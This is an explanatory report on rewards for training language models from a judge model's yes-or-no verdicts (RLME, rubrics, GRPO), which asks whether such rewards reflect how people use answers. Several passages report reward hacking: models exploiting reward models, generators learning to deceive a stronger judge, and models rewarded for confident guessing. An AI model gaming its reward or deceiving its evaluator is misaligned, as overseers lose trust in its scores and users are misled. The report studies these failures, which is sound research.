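# Rewards built from yes-or-no judgements, and whether they track how the answers are used

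## Background: rewards, proxies and questions about answers

Reinforcement learning is a method of training in which a system tries something, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots, use it after a much longer phase in which the model learns to predict text. For some questions the reward is easy to compute, because somebody already knows the right answer. When nobody does, a common substitute is to ask a second model whether the answer is correct, yes or no. These judgements are easy to get and work for almost any question, but a model that learns from them may or may not give answers that serve the people who act on them.

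### Training by comparison

A language model answers a prompt (the text someone types in) by picking one word fragment after another, partly at random, so the same prompt can yield different answers. In reinforcement learning, the trainer samples several answers to one prompt, scores each, and adjusts the model to make the better-scoring answers more probable and the others less so. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this with instruction fine-tuning, an earlier step in which the model learns to reproduce example answers piece by piece. In reinforcement learning, the model learns only from information about which whole answers were better, without example text to copy.

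The Chinese company DeepSeek published the settings of a well-known training run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program gave each answer a reward. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), converted each reward into an "advantage", which is the reward minus the average of the 16 rewards, divided by their standard deviation. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are right. (This example ignores the reward DeepSeek also gave for correct formatting.) The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then raises the probability of the right answers and lowers that of the wrong ones, with a strength that depends on their advantages. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every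 advantage is zero and the rewards for that question have no effect on the update. Over 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The advantages depend only on differences between the rewards for answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all 16 rewards does not change them. The quality of an answer affects the update only through the reward. An aspect of quality that the reward does not reflect can still improve by luck, if it happens to go along with something the reward does reflect, but the training does not push towards it.

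### Where the number comes from

The oldest source of rewards for chatbots is human preference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and its predictions become the reward for answers that no person has read. The first ChatGPT used this technique. The technique is expensive, and Lambert puts the cost of a single human comparison at a dollar or more as of 2026, sometimes above ten dollars. RLHF also assumes, as he notes, that what hired raters prefer in a controlled setting matches what users will want later.

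When a question has a known answer, a program can score the response. Training a model on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the reward is usually 1 or 0. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) lists two typical checks, an exact match with the expected result for mathematics and unit tests for code, which run the code and check its output. DeepSeek told its model to put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box so that a simple rule could find it and compare it with the reference. The company did not use learned reward models for these reasoning tasks because it had observed that models exploit them in large-scale training.

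But matching against a reference answer requires having one, and there is no answer key for a cover letter or a summary of a lease. In other cases a right answer exists in principle, but no one has the time or expertise to write it down for every prompt in a large dataset. *DeepSeek-R1* itself used reward models for its general prompts. One was trained on 66,000 helpfulness comparisons made by an earlier DeepSeek model, and another on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe". DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because it found that using them for longer could lead the model to exploit them.

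This is the appeal of a judge model, a language model that reads an answer and assesses it. A judgement from a frontier model costs less than a cent, by Lambert's figures. As a rule of thumb, he says, AI feedback is less noisy than human feedback but more biased. The higher bias is a problem for training because bias, unlike noise, does not tend to average out over many thousands of answers. A reward that consistently favours a confident tone, for example, will produce a model with a confident tone.

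### Questions that fit any answer

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, distinguish two kinds of question that can be used to judge an answer. A question such as "Is the answer 5?" is about one problem, and whoever writes it must already know that the answer is 5. They use the term *meta-question* for a question such as "Is the answer correct?", which applies to every problem in the dataset and which a person can write without knowing any of the answers. The *generator* is the model in training, which produces the answers, and the *evaluator* is the model or person that judges them. One model can play both roles, as in the paper's first experiment.

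The evaluator's reply, called the *verdict*, is either a yes or no or the probability that the evaluator assigns to "yes". Rentschler and Roberts use the probability, which their method, RLME, turns into a reward with a short formula.

Meta-questions need not be about truth. The same paper also tests whether the reasoning leads logically from the question to an answer, whether the supplied text supports the answer, and whether the solution is between 200 and 500 characters long. Constitutional AI, a method that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, already had a model check its own answers against principles that Lambert paraphrases as questions, such as "Is the answer truthful?" A *rubric* is usually more specific. It is a list of criteria, often written for a single prompt, that an evaluator applies one at a time. In Lambert's example, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts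 for an exhibition, and one criterion is that the response contains exactly five. Rubrics take more work because criteria like this can't be reused for prompts about something else.

The checker in RLVR also fits this description. It is a program that compares an answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0, which amounts to a yes or no to "Is the answer correct?" A judge model answers the same question, but the two reach their verdicts differently and usually differ in reliability.

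The question also has the same wording for every prompt, so it cannot mention anything specific to one of them, such as how close to correct an answer must be to be good enough, or what the person asking stands to lose. In the mathematics experiments of Rentschler and Roberts, the evaluator reads the problem, the solution, and the final answer extracted from the solution. This is enough information for school arithmetic, but it doesn't include who wants the answer or why, unless the problem mentions it.

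### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what a designer actually wants. In 2009, for example, the New Zealand government set a target for hospital emergency departments to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of patients within six hours (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019, *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*). According to *Beyond Targets*, a published comment on that study, the aim was to prevent inappropriately long waits, not to give everybody a six-hour wait. The percentage of patients dealt with within six hours is a proxy for that aim. It is probably a decent one as long as people only record it, since a department that keeps patients waiting all night will have a poor figure. Once managers must hit 95%, staff can also raise the figure by moving a patient out at five hours and fifty minutes because the limit is near, whether or not the move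 helps the patient. Similar targets in England led to well-documented gaming of this general kind.

The British economist Charles Goodhart described the pattern in a 1975 article on monetary policy, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know *Goodhart's law* in a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which is usually credited to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose 1997 article *'Improving ratings'* dealt with audit in British universities. The later wording is a little too strong. *Beyond Targets* points out that the studies which found perverse effects of hospital targets also found genuine improvements. A proxy used as a target can do good for quite a while before it fails, and some of the good may last.

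In reinforcement learning, the reward is the proxy and the training algorithm applies the pressure. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact condition for it. Let r\*(x, y) be the true value of answer y to prompt x, which nobody observes, and let r̃(x, y) be the reward used in training. The reward is misspecified whenever r̃ ranks answers differently from r\*. Ranking matters in GRPO because overrating every answer to a prompt by the same amount does no harm, while scoring a worse answer above a better one pushes the model the wrong way. The survey also cites a stricter definition, under which reward hacking occurs only when training on the proxy lowers the true value. A generator that learns to pad its answers with reassuring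 phrases, and is right as often as before, meets the looser definition but not the stricter one, unless the padding itself makes the answers worse for the reader.

Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and scores worse on new ones by the same measure. With reward hacking, the score can stay high on new examples too, because the measure itself is faulty. Testing on new prompts with the same evaluator may therefore not reveal the problem.

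Catching the fault requires a second, better measure. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judge models to imitate a stronger one, trained generators on the small judges' scores, and had the stronger judge grade the results. When the small judges scored answers without reasoning first, their scores kept rising during training while the stronger judge's scores began to fall. The stronger judge is also only a proxy, and some generators in the study learned to deceive it.

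### The use of an answer and the use of a verdict

In this report, *use* means what a person or a system does with an answer or a verdict, and the consequences for them. The uses of answers are easy to confuse with the uses of verdicts.

People act on answers, for example by taking a medicine, signing a lease or running code. Developers can use a verdict on an answer in several ways. They can use it to train the model that generated the answer, as in RLME. They can also use it to select among finished answers. For example, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes a stage in the making of DeepSeek-R1 in which the model produced many candidate answers and only the best became training examples. Finally, a verdict can guide a revision, as in Constitutional AI, where the model rewrites its answer after a critique.

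Whether a verdict is good depends on how it is used. An evaluator that ranks answers perfectly but states every probability ten points too high is flawless for selection, because the best answer still ranks first. But it misleads someone who reads "90% likely to be correct" and decides on that basis whether to act, since the true figure is 80%. Even an accurate probability is little help to a writer trying to repair a faulty answer unless the writer is also told where the fault is.

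A medical question can show the same thing for answers. Two people ask a chatbot whether a certain hay-fever tablet causes drowsiness. One plans to spend the evening at home with a book, and the other is about to drive a coach through the night. The chatbot tells both that the tablet does not normally cause drowsiness. Each can take the tablet straight away or ring a pharmacist first, which takes a few minutes. If the reply is right, both have an evening without sneezing. If it is wrong, the reader dozes off over the book, and the driver may doze off at the wheel with forty passengers aboard.

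An evaluator asked "Is the answer correct?" should return the same verdict for the reader and the driver, because the facts about the tablet are the same. If the evaluator is only fairly confident, that is enough for the reader but may well not be enough for the driver. How much confidence each needs depends on what they stand to gain and lose. A reply that admitted some doubt, or advised checking the leaflet before driving, would have served the driver better. But if that reply and the original are both correct, the verdict gives the generator no reason to prefer the more cautious one.

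## How a yes-or-no verdict becomes a reward

The simplest way to turn a verdict into a reward is to count yes as 1 and no as 0. In *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this with a model that graded its own answers without an answer key. They gave each question and answer to a frozen copy of the model from before training, with the prompt "Is the answer to the question correct?", and turned its reply into a reward of 1 or 0. For translations and summaries, which are rarely just right or wrong, the copy gave a score from 1 to 10 instead.

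Pang and colleagues expected this to work because judging a text is often easier than writing one. In a preliminary test, the smaller models were about 15% more accurate at checking whether a sentence used a given set of words than at writing such a sentence. Training on the self-assigned rewards then raised a small model's average accuracy on 12 reasoning tasks by 5.6 percentage points (the model had 780 million parameters). Training on the correct answers could help much more. On a set of puzzles about who is lying, the model scored 43.6% before training, 52.9% after training on its own verdicts, and 72.2% after training on the correct answers.

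Counting yes as 1 hides how close the decision was. A reply of yes earns the same reward whether the evaluator gave it a probability of 51% or 99%. RLME, the method that Rentschler and Roberts published in January 2026, keeps the general question but uses the probability. (The name can mislead, because "meta-evaluation" can also mean assessing and improving the evaluator itself, as in *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning*. RLME does not try to improve the evaluator.)

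### The steps of RLME

In each training step, the generator writes several answers to a prompt. Rentschler and Roberts used six. Each evaluator then reads the prompt, one of the answers, a meta-question and an instruction to reply with only yes or no. A language model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, so the training software can look up the probability of the reply the designer wants without the evaluator having to write it. In all the published experiments that reply is yes, though a question such as "Does the solution contradict itself?" would call for no.

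The software combines these probabilities into a single number, the reward r for answer y to prompt x:

r(x, y) = Σⱼ vⱼ Σₖ wₖ log pⱼₖ

- pⱼₖ is the probability that evaluator j gives to the wanted reply to meta-question k, after reading x and y.
- log is the natural logarithm. The log of 1 is 0, and the log of a smaller probability is negative, so with positive weights the best possible reward is 0.
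- wₖ is the weight of meta-question k, and Σₖ adds up the results for all the questions.
- vⱼ is the weight of evaluator j, and Σⱼ adds up the results for all the evaluators.

With one evaluator, one question and both weights at 1, the reward is just log p.

Rentschler and Roberts then turn the rewards into advantages by subtracting the group's average. Unlike DeepSeek, they do not also divide by the standard deviation, because dividing introduces a bias that depends on the question's difficulty. Suppose the probability of yes is 0.99 for two answers to an easy question and 0.9 for two others. Their log rewards differ by only about 0.1, so the advantages are roughly +0.05 and −0.05. Dividing by the standard deviation would stretch these to +1 and −1, the same as for a question with two plainly right answers and two plainly wrong ones.

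Finally, the update makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. A capped correction factor accounts for small changes in the model since it wrote the answers. The update applies only to the text of the answers, and nothing trains the evaluator to give better verdicts. But when the same model both writes and evaluates the answers, each update also changes the evaluator.

### A worked group

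Suppose one evaluator judges four answers to the same prompt on the question "Is the answer correct?", with both weights at 1. The table shows the advantages under RLME and what they would be if the reward were the plain probability.

| Answer | Probability of yes | Log reward | Advantage (log reward) | Advantage (plain probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.11 | +0.70 | +0.30 |
| B | 0.9 | −0.11 | +0.70 | +0.30 |
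| C | 0.5 | −0.69 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| D | 0.1 | −2.30 | −1.50 | −0.50 |

The evaluator gives answer C an even chance of being right. RLME makes the model more likely to produce it, whereas using the plain probability as the reward would make the model less likely to, because the answer is compared with a different average in each case. With a log reward, an answer has a positive advantage if its probability is above the group's geometric mean (the fourth root of the product of the four probabilities), which is 0.45 here. With the plain probability, it must exceed the ordinary average, which is 0.6. The geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary average, so the log reward reinforces every answer that the plain probability would, and sometimes others.

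Answer C's advantage is positive only because answer D's probability is so low. If D had a probability of 0.4, the geometric mean would be 0.63 and C's advantage would be −0.24, although C itself would be the same. RLME compares each answer with the others the generator wrote and has no pass mark. This is less worrying than it may sound, because A and B are reinforced more than six times as strongly as C. As the generator improves, answers like D become rare and answers like C start to get negative advantages. But a positive advantage does not mean that an answer was good enough to act on.

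Under RLME, the logarithm also makes an increase in the probability of yes count for more when that probability is low. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 adds 2.30 to the reward, about 24 times the 0.095 added by raising it from 0.9 to 0.99, even though both are increases of 0.09.

### Does the logarithm help?

The best evidence on this comes from a slightly different kind of reward, which uses reference answers and no judge. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model's reasoning according to the probability the model then gave to the reference answer. They tested a model with three billion parameters on a set of competition mathematics problems. Taking the model's most likely answers, it scored 56.8% when the reward was the log of that probability, 56.5% when it was the plain probability, and 55.9% with an ordinary reward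 of 1 or 0. When the researchers instead sampled answers at random from the model's probabilities, the log reward did clearly worse, at 44.2% against 53.3% for the plain probability and 55.4% for the 1-or-0 reward. They suggest that models trained on the log reward spread their predictions more widely, because the log heavily penalises giving the right answer almost no chance.

The log reward did better on long answers such as proofs. The chance of reproducing a whole reference proof word for word is close to zero however good the reasoning is, so the plain probability gave the model almost nothing to learn from, whereas the logarithm still separated one tiny probability from another. This advantage only partly carries over to RLME, because "yes" is a single short word whose probability is usually not tiny. It could matter for very hard prompts, where an evaluator might give one answer a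 0.1% chance of being correct and another 1%. The plain probabilities differ by only 0.009, but the log rewards differ by 2.3. It is unclear whether the evaluator's probabilities mean much when they are that small.

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) is closer to RLME, since its reward comes from a judge. The judge, a strong model, estimates the probability that it wrote the answer, and a much smaller model learns to write answers that the judge rates as probably its own. In a side comparison of several ways to turn that probability into a reward, the logarithm produced the largest improvement. The log has no lower limit as the probability approaches zero, so the experimenters raised any probability below one in a million to that value before taking the log. Even with that floor, a single answer can dominate its group. If three answers were at 0.9 and a fourth was at the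 floor, the first three would each have an advantage of about +3.4 and the fourth would have about −10.3.

Neither study settles which reward to use when a judge is asked about correctness. The log reward seems a reasonable default, particularly when most answers in a group are bad, but on short answers that are clearly right or wrong, the three kinds of reward can end up very close together.

### The result on school mathematics

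The first experiment by Rentschler and Roberts used GSM8K, a set of word problems at primary or lower secondary school level. The generator was Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. It also evaluated its own answers, using a single question, "Is the answer correct?" For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with RLVR, leaving all other settings unchanged.

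Accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90% with both methods. Over six runs, the RLME curve stayed close to the RLVR curve, although the RLME reward never used the answer key.

The climb from 30% to 90% probably came more from learning the required answer format than from learning arithmetic. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the same base model a score of 87.8% on GSM8K when the prompt includes four worked examples, so the model could already solve most of these problems. RLME's prompt had no examples and required a single integer in a box, with no units or commas and nothing after it. The evaluator's instructions also said that an answer was incorrect if its formatting made it impossible to find. A model that has only learned to continue text can easily fail these requirements even when it can do the arithmetic. Its reward would rise as it learned the format, whether the answer key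 or the evaluator determined that reward.

It is hard to say how much of the gain came from formatting. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) compares several base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. On GSM8K and a harder mathematics set, both kinds of model boxed the answer in 96% to 97% of the outputs where a more flexible program could find one. The difference was large only on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, where the share was 26.6% for the base models and 58.3% for the trained ones. These results suggest that missing boxes don't explain the whole gain, though a base model could still break the other rules.

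A more direct test is to reward only the format. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares this reward with one for a model's confidence in its own answer. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the format reward raised GSM8K accuracy only from 38.1% to 39.3%, while the confidence reward raised it to 49.2%. For a Qwen model that started at 90.6%, the two rewards produced accuracies less than a point apart. These models had already learned to follow instructions, so they had less to gain from a format reward than Qwen3-4B-Base did. Rentschler and Roberts did not run a format-only comparison, which would have settled the question for their model.

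The comparison between RLME and RLVR is more reliable than the size of the gain, since both started from the same model and the same prompt. On these problems, the model's own verdict was about as useful for training as the answer key. That is surprising, even though the evaluator could do most of these sums itself. Problems that the evaluator cannot solve are a much harder test, and people are most likely to lack an answer key for such problems. The result also depends on when training stops, because in a much longer run accuracy eventually collapsed while the reward kept rising.

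### Changing the generator and the evaluator

In a second experiment, Rentschler and Roberts kept a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B-Base as the evaluator and trained five generators with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. Accuracy depended heavily on the generator. This is not too surprising, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the generator already produces at least sometimes, so even a perfect evaluator would be little help to a generator that almost never gets the sum right.

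Rentschler and Roberts then did the reverse, training Qwen3-4B-Base with evaluators from its own model family and four others. The choice of evaluator mattered less. It also made little difference whether the Qwen evaluator changed along with the generator or stayed frozen at its starting point. The researchers consider the smaller effect consistent with the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one, which Pang and colleagues also started from.

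With two of the evaluators, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, accuracy peaked and then declined. A model that is bad at arithmetic may also be bad at marking it, and the Gemma base model of that size scores only 44.0% on GSM8K in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, half of what Qwen3-4B-Base scores with the same four examples. However, the stronger Qwen evaluator also failed in the longer run, so a weak evaluator may only fail sooner. To save computing time, the researchers did not test every generator with every evaluator, so these two experiments may have missed good or bad pairings. All the generators were also small, and a result at four billion parameters may not hold for the far larger models that companies sell.

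### Adding a question about length

The formula allows for more than one question, so Rentschler and Roberts added "Is the length of the solution between 200 and 500 characters?" to the question about correctness. Language models are poor at counting characters, so a program counted them and put the total in the evaluator's prompt. By the end of training, solutions were nearly half as long as those from RLME with only the correctness question, and accuracy did not fall significantly. The generator had replaced sentences of explanation with compact lines of mathematics.

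The researchers call this example trivial, and a program could have checked the length without a language model. The example does show that the evaluator's answer to a second question can steer training without undermining the first objective. But the two goals hardly conflict here, because a school problem rarely needs more than 500 characters of working.

The way the formula combines questions matters more when they conflict, because RLME gives a higher reward to an answer that is passable on every question than to one that is excellent on some and very poor on another. With equal weights, the reward is the log of the two probabilities multiplied together, since adding logs is the same as multiplying probabilities. An answer with 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for length has a product of 0.09. An answer with 0.5 for each has a product of 0.25, so it gets the higher reward even though both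 answers have the same average probability.

### Rubrics: a weighted share of criteria

A rubric combines verdicts differently. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained small models on open-ended medical and scientific questions, each of which came with its own list of criteria. In their standard setup, the judge considers one criterion at a time, writes a short critique and then gives a verdict of true or false. The reward for answer o to prompt x is

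r(x, o) = Σₖ wₖ · 1[zₖ = True] / Σₖ max(wₖ, 0)

Here zₖ is the verdict on criterion k and wₖ is its weight. The bracketed term is 1 if the verdict is true and 0 if false, so the numerator adds up the weights of the criteria the answer meets. The denominator adds up only the positive weights. A criterion that describes a fault can have a negative weight, which lowers the reward when the fault is present but doesn't change the maximum of 1.

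Suppose the coach driver from the hay-fever example mentions tonight's journey in the question. A rubric might give 5 points for stating correctly that the tablet does not normally cause drowsiness, 4 for advising a look at the leaflet before driving, and 1 for keeping to a few sentences, and subtract 5 for suggesting a double dose. A short, correct answer without the advice scores 6 out of 10, or 0.6. Adding the advice raises the score to 10 out of 10, or 1. If the answer also suggests a double dose, the score falls to 5 out of 10, or 0.5.

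The advice about the leaflet now affects the reward, which it could not do under the single question "Is the answer correct?", but someone first had to think of that criterion and write it for this prompt. The standard setup also takes more computation during training. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt, so a rubric of ten criteria would need 80 calls to the judge, each producing a written critique. RLME with one question would need eight calls, without the evaluator writing any text.

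The two formulas can also rank answers differently. Take three criteria with equal weight, and suppose the judge would say true whenever the probability is above one half. One answer has probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05, and another has 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. The first meets two criteria and the second only one, so the rubric rewards are 0.67 and 0.33. RLME's log rewards are about −3.2 and −1.9, so it ranks the second answer higher, because the first has such a low probability on its third criterion. Which ranking is better depends on what that criterion is. If it concerns a warning about driving, a near-certain failure should probably outweigh the two criteria the answer meets, as it does under RLME. If it concerns the number of sentences, the rubric's ranking is more sensible.

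A designer can make a rubric stricter by giving the warning a very large weight. With true-or-false verdicts, a person can read the list and see which criteria earned or lost points. But these verdicts discard the judge's degree of confidence on every criterion, and often leave several answers with the same reward.

### Where use could enter

Neither formula has a term for what a reader does with the answer, so use affects the reward only if a designer anticipates it, starting with the choice of questions. A question can affect more than it asks about. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal*, the judge's question was about authorship, yet the small model improved by 13.0 percentage points on GSM8K and 12.4 on common-sense questions, because answers that looked like the judge's own were also more likely to be correct. A designer could likewise ask "Could the reader safely act on this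 answer without checking it?" across a whole dataset, but the evaluator would have to guess who the reader was unless the prompt described them.

Designers can deal with part of this problem by giving the evaluator more information. The length experiment did this by including a character count, which the evaluator could not have worked out reliably. In principle, the prompt could also include a fact about the user, such as "the person asking drives a coach at night", if somebody had collected it.

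The weights given to the questions can also change which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose that a second question asks whether the answer mentions relevant risks. A blunt answer has a probability of yes of 0.9 for correctness and 0.2 for risks, and a careful one has 0.8 for both. With a weight of 1 on correctness and 0 on risks, the blunt answer wins. If the weight on correctness stays at 1, the careful answer wins when the weight on risks is above 0.085. This threshold is low because the log magnifies the blunt answer's low score on risks. The reader with a book might prefer a weight below the threshold and the coach driver one well above it, but RLME uses a single set of weights for the whole dataset.

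Blending different signals can make a reward reflect more directly how the answers are used. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a reward for a model that rewrites questions to improve retrieval. One part of the reward measures how well retrieval works with the rewritten question. The other comes from a rubric that reflects the judgement of subject experts, who graded roughly 100 examples. The reward is a weighted blend of the two, so someone still has to decide how much weight to give each part.

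In RLME, Rentschler and Roberts have a subject expert set the questions and both sets of weights before training begins. Zhang and colleagues' rubrics are also defined in advance. Training then updates the generator repeatedly, but the definition of a good answer stays the same. Even if most drivers turned out to skip the line about the leaflet, an answer would still earn the 4 points for including it.

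## What a verdict leaves out about the use of an answer

Both formulas give an answer the same reward whoever relies on it, so they leave out how much the answer is worth to a particular person. Decision theory has a standard way to measure that worth. Van Rooy (2003) used it in *Questioning to resolve decision problems* to explain why the same reply can settle a question for one person and leave it open for another.

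### The value of an answer

In van Rooy's account, a person who asks a question is choosing between several actions. She has beliefs about how likely each state of the world is, and a *utility* for each action in each state, which is a number for how good the result would be. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of its utilities, weighted by how probable she thinks each state is. The *value of an answer* is the expected utility of the action that seems best after she hears it, minus that of the action that seemed best before. Both are calculated using her beliefs after hearing the answer.

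By this measure, an answer that leaves her decision unchanged is worth nothing, even if it is true. This seems a little strict, since an answer can also help by confirming a choice, so van Rooy also considers a second measure, which is her best expected utility after the answer minus her best before it. This can be negative, because bad news makes the future look worse even when it prevents a mistake. Averaged over the possible answers to a question, the two measures are equal. By either measure, a question is worth zero if no answer would change what she does.

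In several of his examples, the value of a true answer depends on the situation. A woman about to step off a plane says "Helsinki" when the flight attendant asks if she knows where she is, and the attendant is satisfied. If she gives the same reply to a taxi driver as she gets out of his cab in Helsinki, he concludes that she is lost. Another person wants to know where to buy an Italian newspaper and must choose between walking to the station and the palace. "At least at the station" is an incomplete answer, because the palace may sell Italian newspapers too, but it is enough for her to choose where to walk. An evaluator asked "Is the answer correct?" should say yes in all of these cases.

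### The reader and the coach driver

The hay-fever example shows how far value and reward can come apart. Suppose that without the chatbot's reassurance about the tablet, the reader and the driver would both ring the pharmacist, and count that option as 0. Taking the tablet straight away gains 1 if the reply is right and loses L if it is wrong. If p is the chance that the reply is right, acting on it is worth

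p − (1 − p)L

This is positive when p is greater than L/(1 + L), the *action threshold*. For the person at home with a book, let L be 1, so the threshold is 0.5. For the driver, let L be 9, so the threshold is 0.9. A coach crash is surely worse than that, but a larger L would only move the threshold closer to 1. The last column of the table assumes that the evaluator's probability of yes equals the true chance.

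| Chance the reply is right | Worth of acting, reader (L = 1) | Worth of acting, driver (L = 9) | RLME reward in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.2 | −3.0 | −0.51 |
| 0.8 | +0.6 | −1.0 | −0.22 |
| 0.95 | +0.9 | +0.5 | −0.05 |

When an answer has an 80% chance of being right, acting on it is worth an average of +0.6 to the reader and −1.0 to the driver, but the generator gets the same reward in both cases. A driver who knows the chance is only 80% will ring the pharmacist instead, so the answer is worth 0 to him. He faces the expected loss of 1.0 only if he believes a confident reply and acts on it.

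The reader and the driver also benefit from different improvements. Raising the chance from 0.6 to 0.8 is worth 0.4 to the reader and nothing to the driver, who should ring the pharmacist either way. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 is worth 0.3 to the reader and 0.5 to the driver. The reward rises by 0.29 for the first improvement and 0.17 for the second, regardless of which of them is asking.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the same rule in terms of losses, with the best target for the error rate equal to the loss from abstaining divided by the loss from an error. Compared with acting on a right answer, the driver loses 1 by ringing the pharmacist and 10 by acting on a wrong answer, so he can accept one error in ten. The paper recommends a strict target for picking out terms in medical text, where abstaining loses little, and a looser one for answering customers'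 questions, where it loses a lot.

In this example, the verdict is right, but the question does not capture what the user needs. We can call this problem *use mismatch*, to distinguish it from the more familiar *evaluator error*, in which the verdict is wrong by the standard of the question itself. A stronger evaluator makes fewer errors, but it will still give the reader and the driver the same verdict. Reducing a use mismatch takes a different question, more information about the user, or a reward computed from what the user does.

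### Helpful answers to yes-or-no questions

A correct answer may not serve the asker's purpose, even when the answer is certain and nothing dangerous is at stake. *Modeling Decision Problems for Relevant Answers to Polar Questions*, by Tsvilodub, Franke and Hawkins, starts with a café that has run out of iced tea. If a customer asks, "Do you have iced tea?", the reply "No" is true and answers the question completely. But the customer presumably still wants a drink, so it is more helpful to add that there is iced coffee.

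Their model of this behaviour builds on van Rooy's idea. A cooperative speaker works out what decision the questioner probably faces, then picks the reply that most improves the expected result of that decision. *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (2023) had proposed a related hypothesis, that people add information relevant to the questioner's decision and leave out the rest.

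Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the model with replies that 162 people wrote in one experiment and 130 in another. In the second experiment, a friend asks, "Do you have a blanket?" The person asked has no blanket, but does have a sleeping bag, some bubble wrap, a pillow and a carpet. In one version, the friend has overnight guests, so the sleeping bag is the useful thing to mention. In the other, she needs to pack a large mirror, so the bubble wrap is more useful. People tended to mention only the relevant option, as the model predicted.

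"No", "No, but I have a sleeping bag" and "No, but I have some bubble wrap" are all correct in both versions. If the evaluator assigns all three the same probability of being correct, training a generator on "Is the answer correct?" does not favour the helpful one. A real judge model might give the more helpful reply a slightly higher probability, but the designer would then be relying on a quirk of that judge.

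Language models may be good at guessing what would help. The researchers asked a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to rate how useful each alternative would be to someone who wanted the missing item. Its ratings accounted for 92% of the variation in human ratings in one experiment and 87% in the other. Both experiments used everyday situations with a few options each, so the result may not extend to medicine or law. Still, the result suggests that an evaluator could often take the user's purpose into account if the prompt described the situation and the meta-question called for it.

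### Why a correctness reward favours guessing

A correctness reward also affects whether a model admits that it does not know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models make confident false statements partly because the usual scoring rewards guessing. In one example, they asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

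Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining unless the guess is certain to be wrong. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

Group-based training can make this effect quite strong. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a hard question, of which 15 say "I don't know" and one is a guess. If the guess is wrong, all 16 rewards are 0 and the answers have no effect on the update. If it is right, DeepSeek's version of GRPO gives the guess an advantage of about +3.87 and each "I don't know" about −0.26. Training therefore sometimes rewards the guess and never penalizes it, so over many questions the model learns to guess more often.

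RLME is a little different, because its reward depends on how likely the evaluator rates an answer to be correct. A guess rated as probably wrong will get a low reward. But "I don't know" would probably get no higher a reward, because it is not a correct answer to an arithmetic problem either. In Rentschler and Roberts's school mathematics experiment, the instructions offered no way to abstain.

The 0-or-1 reward implicitly assumes a user who loses nothing by acting on a wrong answer. For such a user, L is 0, so the action threshold is also 0 and any guess is worth trying. A person brainstorming names for a shop is in roughly this position.

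Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on benchmarks, the public tests on which companies compare their models. Nine of the ten well-known benchmarks they examined gave no credit for saying "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its scoring guide an admission of ignorance might score lower than a fair answer containing false statements. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, and the researchers doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination can offset this.

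They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This penalty is L from the hay-fever example. A threshold of 0.5 gives the reader's penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives the driver's penalty of 9. Ideally the penalty would reflect the likely harm, but the researchers consider that impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They would accept a somewhat arbitrary threshold as long as the instructions state it. A single model could then be the best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is above the one stated. Without a stated threshold, some users are better served by a model that answers less readily and others by one that answers more readily, and no model that makes mistakes can be best for all users.

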